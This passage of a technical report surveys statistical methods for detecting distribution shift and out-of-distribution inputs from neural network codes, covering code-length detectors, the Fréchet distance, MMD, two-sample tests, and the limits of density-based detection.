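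Das and Chaudhari prove that codes meeting PolarReg's two conditions have nearly isotropic covariance, with all eigenvalues between 0.88 and 1.12 when $d = 256$. In the 64-dimensional experiment, the early version kept 49 to 53 effective dimensions, against at most 40 for SIGReg. By this measure, the codes that gave better accuracy were more isotropic. Despite the paper's title, the results do not show that codes should have unequal variances.

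### Detecting unfamiliar images by code length

If ambiguous images have short codes, unfamiliar images may have them too. Das and Chaudhari tested this with a vision transformer that was trained on ImageNet with PolarReg and produces 256-dimensional codes. Their detector flags an image if its code's length is unusually small under the chi distribution. The table gives the detector's AUROCs for distinguishing unfamiliar images from ordinary ImageNet validation images.

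| Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, blur of 1 pixel | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, blur of 4 pixels | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, contrast halved | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, contrast cut to a tenth | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, averaged over 4 × 4 blocks | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, averaged over 8 × 8 blocks | 0.99 |
| Galaxies | 0.80 |
| Aerial scenes | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.82 |
| Abdominal CT scans | 0.91 |
| Retina images | 0.95 |

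The detector does no better than chance on mild blur and reduced contrast. The training procedure blurred half the views by up to 2 pixels, varied their contrast, and rewarded the encoder for giving all views of an image the same code. An encoder that learns this well produces codes that don't reflect such changes. This may not matter in some applications, since a classifier that uses the same codes may also be unaffected.

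The results on images from other domains are respectable for a method that uses one number per image and no labels. But galaxies look nothing like ImageNet photographs, and a random galaxy image still had a longer code than a random familiar image a fifth of the time. The evaluation did not include unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs, which are usually harder to detect. The test also flags only unusually short codes, so it would miss images with unusually long ones.

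Code length was more clearly useful as a measure of confidence. A linear probe correctly classified 76.7 per cent of all validation images, but 91.8 per cent of the 10 per cent of images with the longest codes.

Das and Chaudhari say that the detector needs no calibration data, because the chi distribution sets the threshold before training. The AUROCs don't test this claim, since they don't depend on the choice of threshold. The false-alarm rate is quite sensitive to errors in training. For $d = 256$, the chi distribution has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 0.7, and its lower 5 per cent point is 14.8. If familiar codes had an average length of 15.5 with the same spread, the false-alarm rate would be about 17 per cent instead of 5. A few thousand held-out familiar images would be enough to check the rate.

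### A satellite model under shift

*From Surface Forecasting to Observability Forecasting* (Albughdadi, 2026) provides some evidence about how a SIGReg-trained model's codes change under natural shift. The model, adapted from LeWorldModel, encodes each satellite image as 192 numbers and predicts the next code from earlier codes and the weather. It is meant to forecast when clouds will clear enough for a usable image.

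Albughdadi measured the mean and covariance of the codes on four sets of images. The validation and IID sets resemble the training data. The OOD set differs from that data, and the Extreme set is much cloudier, with 31 per cent of pixels clear instead of about 60 per cent. The last column, added for this report, is an upper limit on the effective number of dimensions, calculated from the previous two columns.

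| Images | Average size of a coordinate's mean | Median standard deviation | Average variance | Average size of a covariance | Effective dimensions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.047 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.21 | 25 |
| IID | 0.045 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 25 |
| OOD | 0.124 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 18 |
| Extreme | 0.181 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 10 |

Albughdadi describes the codes of familiar images as approximately isotropic because their means are near zero and their standard deviations near one. The covariances do not support this. They average only 0.21 in absolute value, but across all 18,336 pairs of coordinates that is enough to imply that the codes occupy at most about 25 effective dimensions out of 192. John's test would reject practically every batch of 100 independent codes from familiar images. Any detector for this model would therefore need a mean and covariance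 fitted to familiar codes instead of the nominal $N(0, I)$.

Both shifts are visible relative to that fitted reference. On the OOD set, the mean moves but the variances hardly change. On the Extreme set, the mean moves further and the average variance falls by half. Part of this drop probably comes from preprocessing, which sets all cloudy pixels to zero and so makes very cloudy images look alike.

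The average squared length of the codes also falls by about half on the Extreme set, so a test on short codes like PolarReg's might well detect that shift. On the OOD set the average stays about the same, so such a test would probably miss the shift, though a batch test on the mean could still detect it.

No one has tested these possibilities on this model. Albughdadi reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for detecting sequences with shuffled frames, but that detector uses the error in predicting the next code, not the distribution of the codes. A classical normality test would not detect any of the changes in the table.

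## Monitoring batches of incoming data with codes from a trained network

Most deployed models use encoders that were not trained to produce Gaussian codes. To monitor such a model, an engineer can store the codes of a few thousand familiar inputs and compare each new batch with them. Some comparisons use only the mean and covariance of each set. Two-sample tests compare the sets more directly and assume nothing about the shape of either distribution.

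### The Fréchet distance

Suppose we pair codes from a distribution $P$ with codes from a distribution $Q$, and choose the pairing that makes the average squared distance within pairs as small as possible. That smallest average is the squared Fréchet distance between $P$ and $Q$. It is hard to compute in general, but for two Gaussians it has a closed form:

$$d_F^2 = \|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right).$$

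If the two covariances have the same principal axes, the trace term is the sum of the squared differences between the standard deviations along those axes.

The formula is best known from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is used to evaluate image generators. FID compares real and generated images using 2,048-dimensional codes from Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models*, apply the formula to the codes inside a generator. The formula could equally well be used to compare familiar photographs with new ones.

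The formula uses only means and covariances, so it gives zero whenever two distributions share them. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in the plane by comparing an isotropic Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$ with a mixture of four equally likely Gaussians. *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) places the four at $(\pm\lambda, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\lambda)$. If each component has variance $\tau^2$, the mixture has variance $\tau^2 + \lambda^2/2$ along both axes and no correlation, so setting $\tau^2 = \sigma^2 - \lambda^2/2$ matches the reference. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1.4$, the formula gives zero even though the mixture is four tight spots with standard deviation 0.14 and the reference is a single round cloud.

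Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that every distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance has an FID of zero to some different distribution. If the distribution is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, any non-Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance is an example. Chen also optimised 512 images, starting from noise, until the mean and covariance of their Inception codes matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs.

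The real photographs scored so badly because 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 coordinates accurately. Chen found that the FID between two sets of real CIFAR photographs fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images per set to 1.99 with 25,000. An alarm threshold therefore has to come from familiar batches of the same size as the new ones.

Estimation error also reduces the power of the Fréchet distance. In the earlier 32-dimensional example, a shift added 0.1 to every coordinate, and a two-sample test on the means detected it in about 90 per cent of cases with 200 codes on each side. The shift adds 0.32 to the squared Fréchet distance. But two unshifted samples of 200 codes have a squared distance of about 3, mostly because of errors in the covariances. This distance varies by nearly 0.2 between pairs of samples. Even with a correct threshold, the Fréchet distance would detect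 the shift only about half the time.

### Whether Inception and CLIP codes are Gaussian

In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) tested FID's assumption that the codes are Gaussian. They projected each dataset's codes onto 1,000 random directions and applied D'Agostino's test, which combines skewness and kurtosis, to each projection. They compared Inception with CLIP, a model of images and text whose codes had 512 coordinates. The table gives the average p-values. AFHQ contains animal faces, and NotImageNet32 contains images sampled from a generative model.

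| Images | CLIP | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| AFHQ, wild animals | 0.016 | $4 \times 10^{-192}$ |
| AFHQ, dogs | 0.189 | $1 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| CelebA | 0.067 | $2 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| NotImageNet32 | 0.133 | 0.005 |
| ImageNet | 0.093 | $6 \times 10^{-59}$ |

For Gaussian codes the average would be about 0.5, so neither encoder's codes pass the test. The Inception average for wild animals is so low that every projection must have failed by a wide margin, because an average of 1,000 p-values is at least a thousandth of the largest one. Most projections of high-dimensional data look nearly Gaussian if the codes have similar lengths and are nearly orthogonal, so these codes probably vary a lot in length or have most of their variance in a few directions. The p-values also depend on the number of images, so ranking the datasets by them is risky.

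Jayasumana and colleagues applied Mardia's two tests and the Henze–Zirkler test to the Inception and CLIP codes of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. All three tests rejected normality for both sets of codes, with p-values of practically zero.

For Inception, two of these rejections are weak evidence against normality if the tests used their standard formulas. With 30,000 Gaussian codes in 2,048 dimensions, Mardia's kurtosis averages about 280 below its large-sample value, which is more than eight standard errors, so a two-sided test would reject Gaussian codes. The Henze–Zirkler statistic equals 1, to within rounding, for almost any set of codes with this many dimensions. The skewness test is biased towards accepting normality, so its rejection is evidence that the codes are not Gaussian. That conclusion is plausible even without a test because, as Jayasumana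 and colleagues point out, a classifier that separates 1,000 classes should produce codes in at least 1,000 clusters.

The Fréchet formula is still usable when the codes are not Gaussian, because it gives a lower bound on the true Fréchet distance between any two distributions with the given means and covariances. A value well above those of familiar batches is therefore good evidence of a shift, but a low value does not rule one out.

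### Two-sample tests

A simple way to test for a difference between two samples is to run the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each coordinate separately. With $K$ coordinates there are $K$ chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction allows an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at most $\alpha$, regardless of how the coordinates depend on one another.

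The correction makes the tests insensitive on small batches. With 512 coordinates and $\alpha = 0.05$, a p-value has to be below 0.0001. With a large reference set and a batch of 16 codes, the mean of a Gaussian coordinate would have to shift by roughly 1.5 standard deviations for an even chance of detection. With a batch of 64, it would have to shift by roughly 0.7. If only the correlations between coordinates change, the tests can't detect the change at any batch size, because each coordinate's own distribution stays the same.

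Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole codes. It uses a kernel $k$, a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for nearby codes and close to 0 for distant ones. For reference codes $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ and new codes $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, an unbiased estimate of the squared discrepancy is

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(z_i,z_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j).$$

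The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. When a Gaussian kernel measures similarity, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In a four-cluster experiment by Jayasumana and colleagues, MMD grew steadily as the clusters moved apart, while the Fréchet formula stayed at zero.

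A permutation test usually sets the threshold. The test pools the two sets, randomly reassigns the labels "reference" and "new", and recomputes the statistic, repeating the reassignment $B$ times. If $b$ of these values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. This p-value is valid for any distribution of codes, provided the codes are independent draws.

MMD can be weak at detecting a shift when the new codes differ from the reference codes only in being more tightly packed. Suppose each set has 100 codes in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation in each dimension of 1 for the reference codes and 0.9 for the new ones. With a Gaussian kernel whose width is the typical distance between codes, the average similarity is 0.608 within the reference set, 0.668 within the new set and 0.637 between them. The squared MMD is 0.0014, less than two standard deviations of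 its sampling noise, while the difference between the two within-set similarities is 0.060, about ten standard deviations.

Chen explains that one within-set similarity rises above its value under permutation while the other falls below it, so their changes cancel in the MMD but add up in the difference between the two similarities. Chen's test, ZID, therefore uses both the combined similarity and the difference, for each of three similarity measures. The sign of the difference shows whether the new codes are too concentrated or too spread out. This would help with the very cloudy satellite images, whose codes had about half the usual variance. Chen evaluated ZID on controlled changes to codes and on image generators, so its value for monitoring is still untested.

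### Simulated shifts in small images

Rabanser and colleagues ran a comparison that many later papers on monitoring cite. They used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and changed 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the new images. The changes included Gaussian noise, adversarial perturbations, and combinations of rotation, translation and zoom. They also removed images of one class, alone or with other changes. They tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5 per cent significance level, repeating each experiment on five random splits of the data.

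They ran the two-sample tests on raw pixels and on several kinds of code, including the probabilities that an existing classifier assigns to the ten classes. They also trained a domain classifier to distinguish reference images from new ones, and reported a shift if its accuracy on held-out images was better than chance. The table gives the percentage of shifts that some of these methods detected. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests use the Bonferroni correction.

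| Codes | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Untrained autoencoder | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |
| Domain classifier | Accuracy above chance | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

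The classifier's ten probabilities worked best, and a deployed classifier already computes them. The separate tests on each coordinate did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction for multiple testing. The domain classifier did badly with few images, since it needs half of them for training.

Detection rates differ widely between types of shift, which an average over all shifts doesn't show. Using class probabilities and 100 images, Rabanser and colleagues detected 67 per cent of medium rotations, translations and zooms, but only 7 per cent of the shifts that removed images of one class. They needed 10,000 images to detect 70 per cent of those removals. With 100 images, they also detected 64 per cent of shifts that affected every image, but 25 per cent of those that affected a tenth of the images. The figures for individual shifts appear to come from 30 runs each, so differences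 of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The layer that supplies the codes can matter as much as the test. Fang and colleagues looked for the single direction that best separated the codes of real images from those of generated images. The two sets of codes were moderately distinct in the latent space, but almost perfectly separable in one of the decoder's layers, with an AUROC of 0.999. A later layer can't contain more information about its input than an earlier one, so the decoder must have made an existing difference easier for a linear projection to find.

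### Aerial photographs in short windows

Almansour and Tonguz provide more recent evidence, from a natural rather than a simulated shift. They trained three classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and compared its codes, taken from the layer just before each classifier's output, with those of two other collections, AID and UCMerced. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points on AID and by 7 to 14 on UCMerced. They divided the new photographs into windows of 16, 32 or 64 and recorded how often each detector raised an alarm.

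Detection generally improved with larger windows, but it also depended heavily on the detector. For the ResNet-18 classifier on UCMerced photographs, the Cramér–von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate, even with 16 photographs. This test resembles Kolmogorov–Smirnov, but adds up the squared gaps over all values instead of taking the largest gap. The Hellinger distance between histograms rarely detected the shift in small windows. Results varied between classifiers and collections, so Almansour and Tonguz advise choosing a detector under the conditions of the intended application.

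The detection rate is the share of shifted windows that trigger an alarm, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100 per cent. Before choosing the Cramér–von Mises test on this evidence, one should run it on windows of familiar photographs and count the false alarms. The Hellinger distance may have done badly partly because its alarm threshold was strict.

They also measured computing time, since a drone may have to react quickly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran faster in the Alibi-Detect software library than in NannyML. MMD was among the faster methods because its implementation used a graphics processor. For single images, computing the Mahalanobis distance took 3.7 milliseconds, while finding the largest logit took 0.15 milliseconds.

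The measurements leave out the time needed to collect a window, which may be much longer. At one photograph per second, a window of 64 takes over a minute. Video at 30 frames per second fills it in about two seconds, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the window contains far fewer than 64 independent images. The p-values are calculated as if the images were independent, so they would be too small and false alarms would be common.

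### Shifts that change a few coordinates most

Whether to test coordinates separately or together depends on how a shift spreads over them. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, measured this on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, using a vision transformer with 768-dimensional codes. They compared each image's code before and after corruption and recorded which coordinate changed the most. For contrast changes, fewer than 20 coordinates accounted for the largest change in 95 per cent of the images. For every corruption, fewer than 50 accounted for the largest change in 80 per cent.

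When a shift is concentrated in a few coordinates, testing each coordinate separately detects it more often than a pooled test does. Suppose that familiar codes have 768 independent coordinates with mean zero and variance 1, and that we test a batch of 64. If five coordinates move by half a standard deviation, testing each coordinate's mean with a Bonferroni correction detects the shift in 97 per cent of batches. The pooled statistic $n\|\bar z\|^2$ detects it in 63 per cent, because it includes the noise from the 763 coordinates that did not move. If all 768 coordinates move by a sixteenth of a standard deviation instead, the pooled statistic detects the shift in over 99 per cent of batches and the separate tests in 17 per cent.

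The findings in *NEO* do not quite establish that real shifts are concentrated. The coordinate that changes the most may just have a large variance, and the other coordinates may also change by smaller but detectable amounts. Choosing between the tests would require dividing each coordinate's change by its standard deviation over familiar images. Without these values, running both tests, each at half the significance level, is a simple precaution.

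Murphy and colleagues also found that much of the change in the codes was a shift in their mean, common to all images. Under strong Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between an image's clean and corrupted codes was −0.44. Subtracting the shared shift raised it to 0.51, and also subtracting a separate shift for each class raised it to 0.64. A test on the batch mean is well suited to detecting such a change. Classical normality tests are poorly suited to it because they first subtract the batch's own mean, which removes the shared shift.

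The shared shift also caused some of the classifier's errors. Subtracting the running mean of the new codes, after adapting on a single batch of 64 images, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6 to 59.2 per cent.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Shifts that are easy to detect do not always cause errors. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects seen from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, then tested it on angles between 180 and 355. The two-sample tests clearly detected the change of angle, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a significant difference between MNIST's official training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which does not noticeably harm a digit classifier.

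Changes in class proportions are an especially common source of such alarms. A drone that flies along a coast will photograph mostly beaches, whatever their proportion in the training data. The codes within each class may be distributed exactly as before, but the mixture is different, so a two-sample test should reject. Suppose the codes of two classes are 10 standard deviations apart, and the class proportions change from 50:50 to 60:40. With 400 new inputs and a large reference set, a test on the mean along the line between the classes would raise an alarm about 98 per cent of the time.

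Such a change doesn't make the classifier less accurate within any class, but it can raise or lower the overall error rate. A classifier that mislabels 2 per cent of one class and 20 per cent of the other has an error rate of 11 per cent when the two classes are equally common. If the easier class grows to 80 per cent of the inputs, the monitor may raise an alarm even though the error rate has fallen to 5.6 per cent.

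One way to avoid these alarms is to resample the reference codes so that their class proportions match those the classifier predicts for the new batch. The two-sample test then mostly measures changes within classes. However, this method relies on the classifier's predictions, which a harmful shift may distort.

Labels are the most direct way to tell whether a shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful from harmless shifts with far fewer labels than images. The method works well for finding a small group of badly affected inputs, but it selects the most unusual ones, so accuracy on them may be much lower than overall accuracy. A random sample avoids this bias. With 200 labelled images and a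 true accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 2 percentage points.

### Estimating a failure rate from codes

Without labels, monitoring requires an assumption that connects the codes to failures. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes such an assumption explicit for physical systems such as power grids. Each system receives a context, such as its electrical loads, and then follows a trajectory that either stays within safe limits or fails. After deployment, the operator observes only the contexts and wants to know whether more than a tolerated share $\alpha$ of them lead to failure.

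An encoder turns each context into a code. Zheng and colleagues train it on contexts with known trajectories, so that the codes help to reconstruct the trajectories and are roughly uniform on a cube. Let $R_0$ be the distribution of the codes of safe contexts and $R_1$ that of failing ones. The assumption is that both distributions stay the same after deployment, so that only the proportion $p$ of failing contexts can change. The new codes then have the distribution

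$$Q_p = (1-p)R_0 + pR_1.$$

The test compares this with the mixture $Q_{\alpha/2}$, which lies in the middle of the tolerated range. Subtracting one from the other gives $(p-\alpha/2)(R_1-R_0)$. For a suitable distance $D$, such as the square root of the squared MMD, it follows that

$$D(Q_p, Q_{\alpha/2}) = \left|p-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right| D(R_0,R_1).$$

The failure rate is therefore within tolerance exactly when the distance is at most $\frac{\alpha}{2}D(R_0,R_1)$. If the tolerance is 10 per cent, failure rates of 0 and 10 per cent both give a distance equal to this limit, and a rate of 20 per cent gives a distance three times as large. In practice the threshold must also allow for sampling noise. Zheng and colleagues draw artificial batches, with failure rates between 0 and $\alpha$, from labelled baseline codes and set the threshold high enough for all of these rates.

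Zheng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated mechanical systems at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The actual rates were 14 and 13 per cent, and the method missed at most 2 per cent of representative harmful shifts. An ordinary two-sample test on the raw contexts raised a false alarm in every trial, because the contexts had changed in ways that did not make the systems less safe. The method also did well on a power-grid benchmark, but in that test they varied only the proportion of unstable cases, which guaranteed that the method's assumption held.

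Without the assumption, no amount of unlabelled data can determine the failure rate. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that behave identically on all the baseline data but respond differently to new contexts, and only one exceeds the tolerated failure rate. Both systems produce the same observations, so any test must return the same result for both.

For an image classifier, where "failure" would mean a wrong prediction, the same argument would not hold under the corruptions in *NEO*. These corruptions move the codes of all images together, so correctly and incorrectly classified images would both have new code distributions, contrary to the assumption. The distance from the reference would then no longer measure the error rate.

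The method tolerates small violations. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ each move by at most $\varepsilon$, raising the threshold by $\varepsilon$ still controls false alarms but reduces power. Zheng and colleagues suggest that future work could bound $\varepsilon$ with a small labelled sample from deployment. An operator with such a sample could also estimate the failure rate directly by counting the failures in it.

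## Limits that no statistic of the codes removes

Better statistics, larger batches and thresholds set on familiar data solve many of the problems in the earlier sections, but they can't detect a shift that leaves no trace in the codes or identify which shifts an engineer should expect.

### What the encoder discards

If two populations of inputs have the same distribution of codes, no test on the codes can tell them apart, however large the sample. For example, suppose an encoder begins by averaging the three colour channels of each photograph. If a camera fault swaps red and blue, every photograph keeps the code it would have had without the fault, so a test on the codes raises an alarm only as often as it would on unchanged data.

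The loss is usually partial, but it still limits the power of any test on a single input. If the distributions of familiar and OOD codes share 80 per cent of their probability, no such test with a level of 5 per cent can have power above 25 per cent.

Training encourages this loss of information, because a classifier needs only the features that separate its classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this one of their main objections to detecting OOD inputs with classifiers. In a small example from the extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy gave dogs nearly the same codes as cats. Mahalanobis distance on those codes had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs.

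*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) trains encoders to discard changes so that a shift detector raises no alarm. The detector processes the training data in the order they were collected. For each new code, it finds the distance to the nearest other code so far and ranks this distance among those of the earlier codes. Without a shift, the ranks are uniformly distributed. The detector places imaginary bets against uniformity, starting with a capital of 1, and raises an alarm if the capital ever exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent. Majumdar adds the capital to the training loss, so the encoder learns codes that keep the capital small.

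In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to place a block in a bowl from 300 demonstrations, and the colours of the table and bowl changed slightly after every hundred demonstrations. The capital rose sharply after the first change with raw images or the codes of an ordinary network, but not with the new codes. With the new codes, the robot also coped with colours well outside the range of the demonstrations, on which the ordinary network did much worse.

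That success is the best reply to the worry about lost information. A model that uses only the codes can't react to a change that doesn't affect them, so an alarm would often be a nuisance, like the alarms for harmless shifts in the previous section. But the reply fails when the right answer depends on information the encoder ignores. If a dog has the same code as a cat, the network will label it a cat, as confidently as it labels real cats.

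Majumdar points out that a shift hidden from one detector may still trigger another, and that the encoder learns to ignore only the kinds of change that occur in training. The demonstrations varied the blue and green components of the colours but never the red, so a red table could still produce unusual codes.

An engineer can recover some of the lost information by also monitoring the codes of a second encoder trained for another purpose. An invertible flow, as in *The Signal in the Noise*, discards no information, but the test then reduces the flow's 3,072 coordinates to two numbers.

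Another remedy is to train the encoder on examples from outside the familiar distribution. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* recommends this to counter "feature collapse", in which familiar and OOD inputs have the same features. This training works best when the examples resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "OOD". The classifier recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

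### Density changes with the coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a perfect model of the familiar distribution is not enough to guarantee that anomalies are detected, because the density of an input depends on the coordinates that describe it.

One dimension is enough to see the problem. Let $x$ have density $p_X$, and describe the same inputs by $z = f(x)$, where $f$ is smooth and increasing. A short interval around $x$ contains the same probability as before, but its width changes by a factor of $f'(x)$. The density therefore becomes

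$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{f'(x)}.$$

Stretching a region lowers its density, and compressing it raises the density. For example, let $x$ follow $N(0,1)$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$. If $z = \Phi(x)$, the density of $z$ is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. If $z = \Phi(\sqrt2\,x)$, the density is $e^{x^2/2}/\sqrt2$, which increases as $x$ moves away from 0.

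| Value of $x$ | Density of $x$ | Density of $\Phi(x)$ | Density of $\Phi(\sqrt2\,x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.352 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 1 | 64 |

A test that flags the 5 per cent of familiar inputs with the lowest density will flag values beyond ±1.96 if density is measured in the original coordinate, but values of $x$ within about 0.06 of zero if it is measured in the last column's coordinate. The two versions flag entirely different inputs, although both have a perfect density model and the correct false-alarm rate.

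Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can produce almost any ranking this way. A map with slope $p_X(x)/s(x)$ gives each input $x$ the density $s(x)$, for any chosen positive $s$ bounded away from zero. The typicality test has the same weakness, because after the map $\Phi$ every input has exactly the average log density and the test flags nothing.

In two or more dimensions, requiring the codes to be Gaussian doesn't determine which inputs get typical codes and which get outlying ones. Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous, invertible map that swaps a typical code with an outlying one without changing the overall distribution. They first transform the distribution to a uniform one, where the two points lie inside a small ball, on opposite sides of its center. They rotate the ball's inner shells by 180 degrees and the outer ones by less and less, down to zero at the surface. This swaps the points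 without changing any volumes, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first transformation restores the Gaussian.

Unlike the rotation considered earlier, such a map can change the length of a code. If it were added to the end of a perfect flow, an image whose code had a typical length could end up with a code of extreme length. So even perfectly Gaussian codes don't determine which images a test on length will flag.

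No one trains a network to defeat its own detector in this way, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely tamper with inputs to defeat density methods. But ordinary coordinates also depend on arbitrary choices, such as how a camera maps light to pixel values. In one of their examples, almost all pixels are nearly black and about one in a thousand is white. The range of values for the white pixels has a thousandth of the volume of the range for the nearly black ones, so the two groups have the same density. A density test flags neither group, but it does flag a few pixels of a particular dark grey.

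Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reply that a density of zero stays zero under any change of coordinates. If an image of a house number could never appear in the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would always rank it below every CIFAR-10 image. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. Their answer is stronger for the detectors discussed here, because a Gaussian reference gives every possible code positive density.

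Another defence of density is that it is the right score in a particular set of coordinates. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that ranking by density has the best possible AUROC if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed, because the likelihood ratio is then a constant divided by the in-distribution density. However, uniformity depends on the coordinates, so choosing them implicitly makes an assumption about how OOD inputs are distributed.

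The assumption may be reasonable for some codes. Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the codes of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and its density separated individual CIFAR-100 images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.869. The divergence detector on flow codes reached only 0.541 on the same pair of datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, however, the diffusion model's AUROC fell to 0.731.

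A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, for the same reason that an invertible map leaves the KL divergence unchanged. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method and not just a patch for failures of density. But using it requires specifying the second density. Comparing whole populations also helps, although a change of coordinates may make a difference between them harder to detect.

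### No test beats chance against every alternative

A test that examines one input at a time cannot detect every distribution shift. If an image passes the test, a population made up only of copies of that image differs from the familiar one, but the test will flag none of its members.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove a more general result that covers every threshold at once. A test statistic reduces an input to one number, so many inputs normally share each value. Moving probability among inputs that share a value can produce a different population with exactly the same distribution of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5. This is true even if the statistic uses perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution.

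The log density of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so it can't detect changes that preserve this distance for every point. One such change produces the shared-sign distribution from the simulations of classical tests, which has two empty quadrants. Another moves every point to a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the origin.

Larger batches don't remove the limit, because by Janssen's result no batch is large enough to detect most departures of a given size.

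The choice of statistic therefore involves a trade-off, and a wrong model can even score higher than the correct one. Li and colleagues consider familiar data from $N(0,1)$ and OOD data from $N(2,1)$. Under the correct model, values far from zero on either side have low density, and the AUROC is 0.855. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it fit the familiar data very badly, but density then decreases from left to right across all the data. This gives the best possible ranking for this alternative, and the AUROC rises to 0.921. If the OOD data had come from $N(-2,1)$ instead, the correct model would still score 0.855, but the wrong one would score 0.079.

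Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found a similar effect with images. They used samples from an existing Glow model as the familiar data, so they knew the true density, and briefly trained a second Glow model on 40,000 of those samples. Using the true density to detect CelebA faces gave an AUROC of 0.96. Using the second model's density gave 0.98, even though that model fitted the familiar data less well.

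Restricting the possible OOD distributions makes guarantees possible. If the OOD distribution is known, the likelihood ratio is the best test. If it is known only that OOD inputs lie where the density of familiar inputs is exactly zero, a perfect model of that density separates the two completely.

However, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that this second guarantee is fragile. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar inputs and 10,000 possible OOD inputs. A model that wrongly assigns 1 per cent of its probability to the OOD inputs gives each of them a probability of 1 in a million and each familiar input 0.99 in a million. Every OOD input then ranks above every familiar one, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. But the average negative log-likelihood on familiar data rises only from 13.82 to 13.83, and 99 per cent of the model's samples are still familiar, so neither the likelihood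 nor the samples would reveal the problem.

For reliable detection from batches, it is enough to assume that the shift is not too small under a chosen distance, such as the MMD. With a kernel whose values lie between 0 and 1, the sampling error of the estimated MMD shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the distributions. A single batch size is therefore enough to detect every shift whose MMD exceeds a given value. The guarantee does not cover shifts that produce only a small MMD, and with a badly chosen kernel in 256 dimensions these may include most of the shifts that matter.

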